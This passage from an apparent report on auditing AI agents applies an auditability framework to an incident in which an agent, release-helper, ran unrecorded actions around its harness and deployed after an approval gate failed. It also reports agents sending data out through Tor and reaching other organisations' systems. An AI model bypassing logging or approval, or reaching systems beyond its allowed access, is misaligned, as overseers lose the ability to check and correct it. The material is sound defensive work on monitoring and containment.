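The team should start with the two unrecorded actions, even though coverage has the highest score of the four. Nobody can check their arguments, approval or effects, and whatever path they took around the harness is still open. If both were harmless reads, the team can move on quickly. If one was a deployment, release-helper should lose its permission to deploy until the harness records that path.

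The 18 recorded actions have 18 missing fields in total, so each action could be missing the same one. If that field is the approver, every rule about approvals is undecidable, which might account for all three undecidable rules. In that case, one change to the harness would raise both fidelity and decidability to 1.0.

Two of the eight actions without a full chain are the unrecorded ones. The other six may share a cause, such as a sub-agent that doesn't store its parent ID.

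The average of the four results is 0.77, which would hide all of this. The team could raise it to 0.80 by filling in the 18 fields, even if those fields held nothing more important than a tool's version number, and still not know what the two missing actions did. An average also gives a lost deployment the same weight as a lost file search.

Nian and colleagues' definition requires seven of the measures to meet separate thresholds instead of averaging them, but they offer no evidence on where to set the thresholds. The team could reasonably require complete coverage and a full chain every time for deployments, payments and deletions, and accept less for reading a file.

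The rules themselves need a check, because a team with no rules gets a perfect decidability score by definition.

### The Auditability Card as a checklist

The same paper proposes an Auditability Card, a short form with six questions for anyone who publishes or deploys an agent. A reviewer can use it as a checklist by asking for evidence with each answer:

| Question on the card | Evidence to request | Release-helper after OPS-412 |
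|---|---|---|
| Which relevant actions does the system record? | One recorded call to each tool with an outside effect | The edit and the deployment, with arguments and results |
| Which phases does it cover? | A retry, a refusal and a handover from a trial | Test-runner's retry, for a reader who follows the parent ID |
| Which rules can software check? | Each rule, with the fields it needs | The approval rule, but the gate failed to enforce it |
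| What responsibility chain is available? | A chain that starts from a live credential | Payments-ci to release-helper to Maria |
| What protects the record from changes? | The result of checking a copy that someone has altered | A signed chain, with its latest hash held by security |
| What happens when logs are missing? | The results of the field-removal exercise | Payments-ci and the commit both keep the run ID |

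The reviewer should add a seventh question about who owned the agent at the time, since the card doesn't ask.

Nian and colleagues fill in a sample card for Aegis, their own gate for tool calls. They disclose that it has an incomplete delegation chain and no built-in way to recover missing logs. These admissions are useful, but a less careful developer could leave them out, and without evidence a card is only the developer's description of the product.

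### What the scan of six projects shows

Nian and colleagues scanned six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, and got 617 security findings. They use these findings as evidence that agents are poorly prepared for audits. The scanner classed 269 of the findings as critical, and about 64 percent concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model.

*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner with rules for dangerous tool inputs, unsafe prompts, exposed credentials, risky configuration and excessive privileges. In a test on 22 samples, the scanner found 40 of 42 known flaws and raised six false alarms. The rules the paper describes don't check whether a deployment leaves a log entry or whether that entry names an approver.

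The scan therefore can't show how complete the six projects' logs are. A project with no findings might keep no logs at all. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the findings don't measure auditability directly, but argue that a system with these weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is an inference, though a plausible one for a flaw that lets an attacker run commands, because the attacker might alter the log.

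The number of findings is hard to interpret too. A later version of the tool reported 680 findings when the group scanned OpenClaw, and automatic sorting classed about nine in ten as likely false positives. Most of those arose because OpenClaw trusts its plug-ins by design. Nian and colleagues say that predicting gaps in the record from source code is an unsolved problem. For now, a team can use a scanner to find exposed credentials but needs a trial run to find missing log entries.

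### Finding and stopping the right runs

On the morning of 16 September, the on-call engineer should first restore the 30-second timeout. Release-helper's run ended the previous afternoon, so stopping the agent would leave the faulty setting in production.

Investigators can then use the identifiers to find how far the damage extends. A search for build-5521 and orders with two successful charges lists the customers who need refunds. A search for test-runner runs whose last test covered less than their first finds other deployments that may have gone out after a hidden failure. Neither search would be possible if the logs contained only the name "release-helper" and the word "passed".

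In an incident where agents are still working, responders can choose how much to stop:

| Identifier | What it lets responders stop |
|---|---|
| Run ID | One run |
| Parent instance ID | All the sub-agents that one instance started |
| Agent version | Every live run of a faulty release |
| Agent's own credential | All of release-helper's access, including harmless runs |
| Shared account | Every agent and job that uses it |

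They should usually stop the parent before its sub-agents, because release-helper might start another test-runner if one fails. They also need to search queues and schedules for the run ID, since a deployment already waiting can go ahead without the agent. Unless the receiving service checks for cancelled tokens, a token may keep working until it expires, which was five minutes after issue in the OPS-412 example.

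SC Media warns that teams may restrict the wrong identity if they don't confirm the delegation chain. If the log showed only Maria's name, responders might close her account and leave release-helper running on its own credential.

Fast containment also depends on noticing the problem. In an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team contained the incident within an hour, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*.

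After stopping a run, responders have to find out which outside systems it reached. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also got into the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a computing company, and a user's account at another service. If every outgoing call carries the run ID, responders can list the organisations they need to warn.

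The rehearsal can also test this. The engineer starts two trial runs of release-helper, each with its own sub-agent, and the investigator asks usr-1140 to stop one of them. The team passes if that run and its sub-agent stop, nothing from it remains in a queue, and the other run finishes its work.
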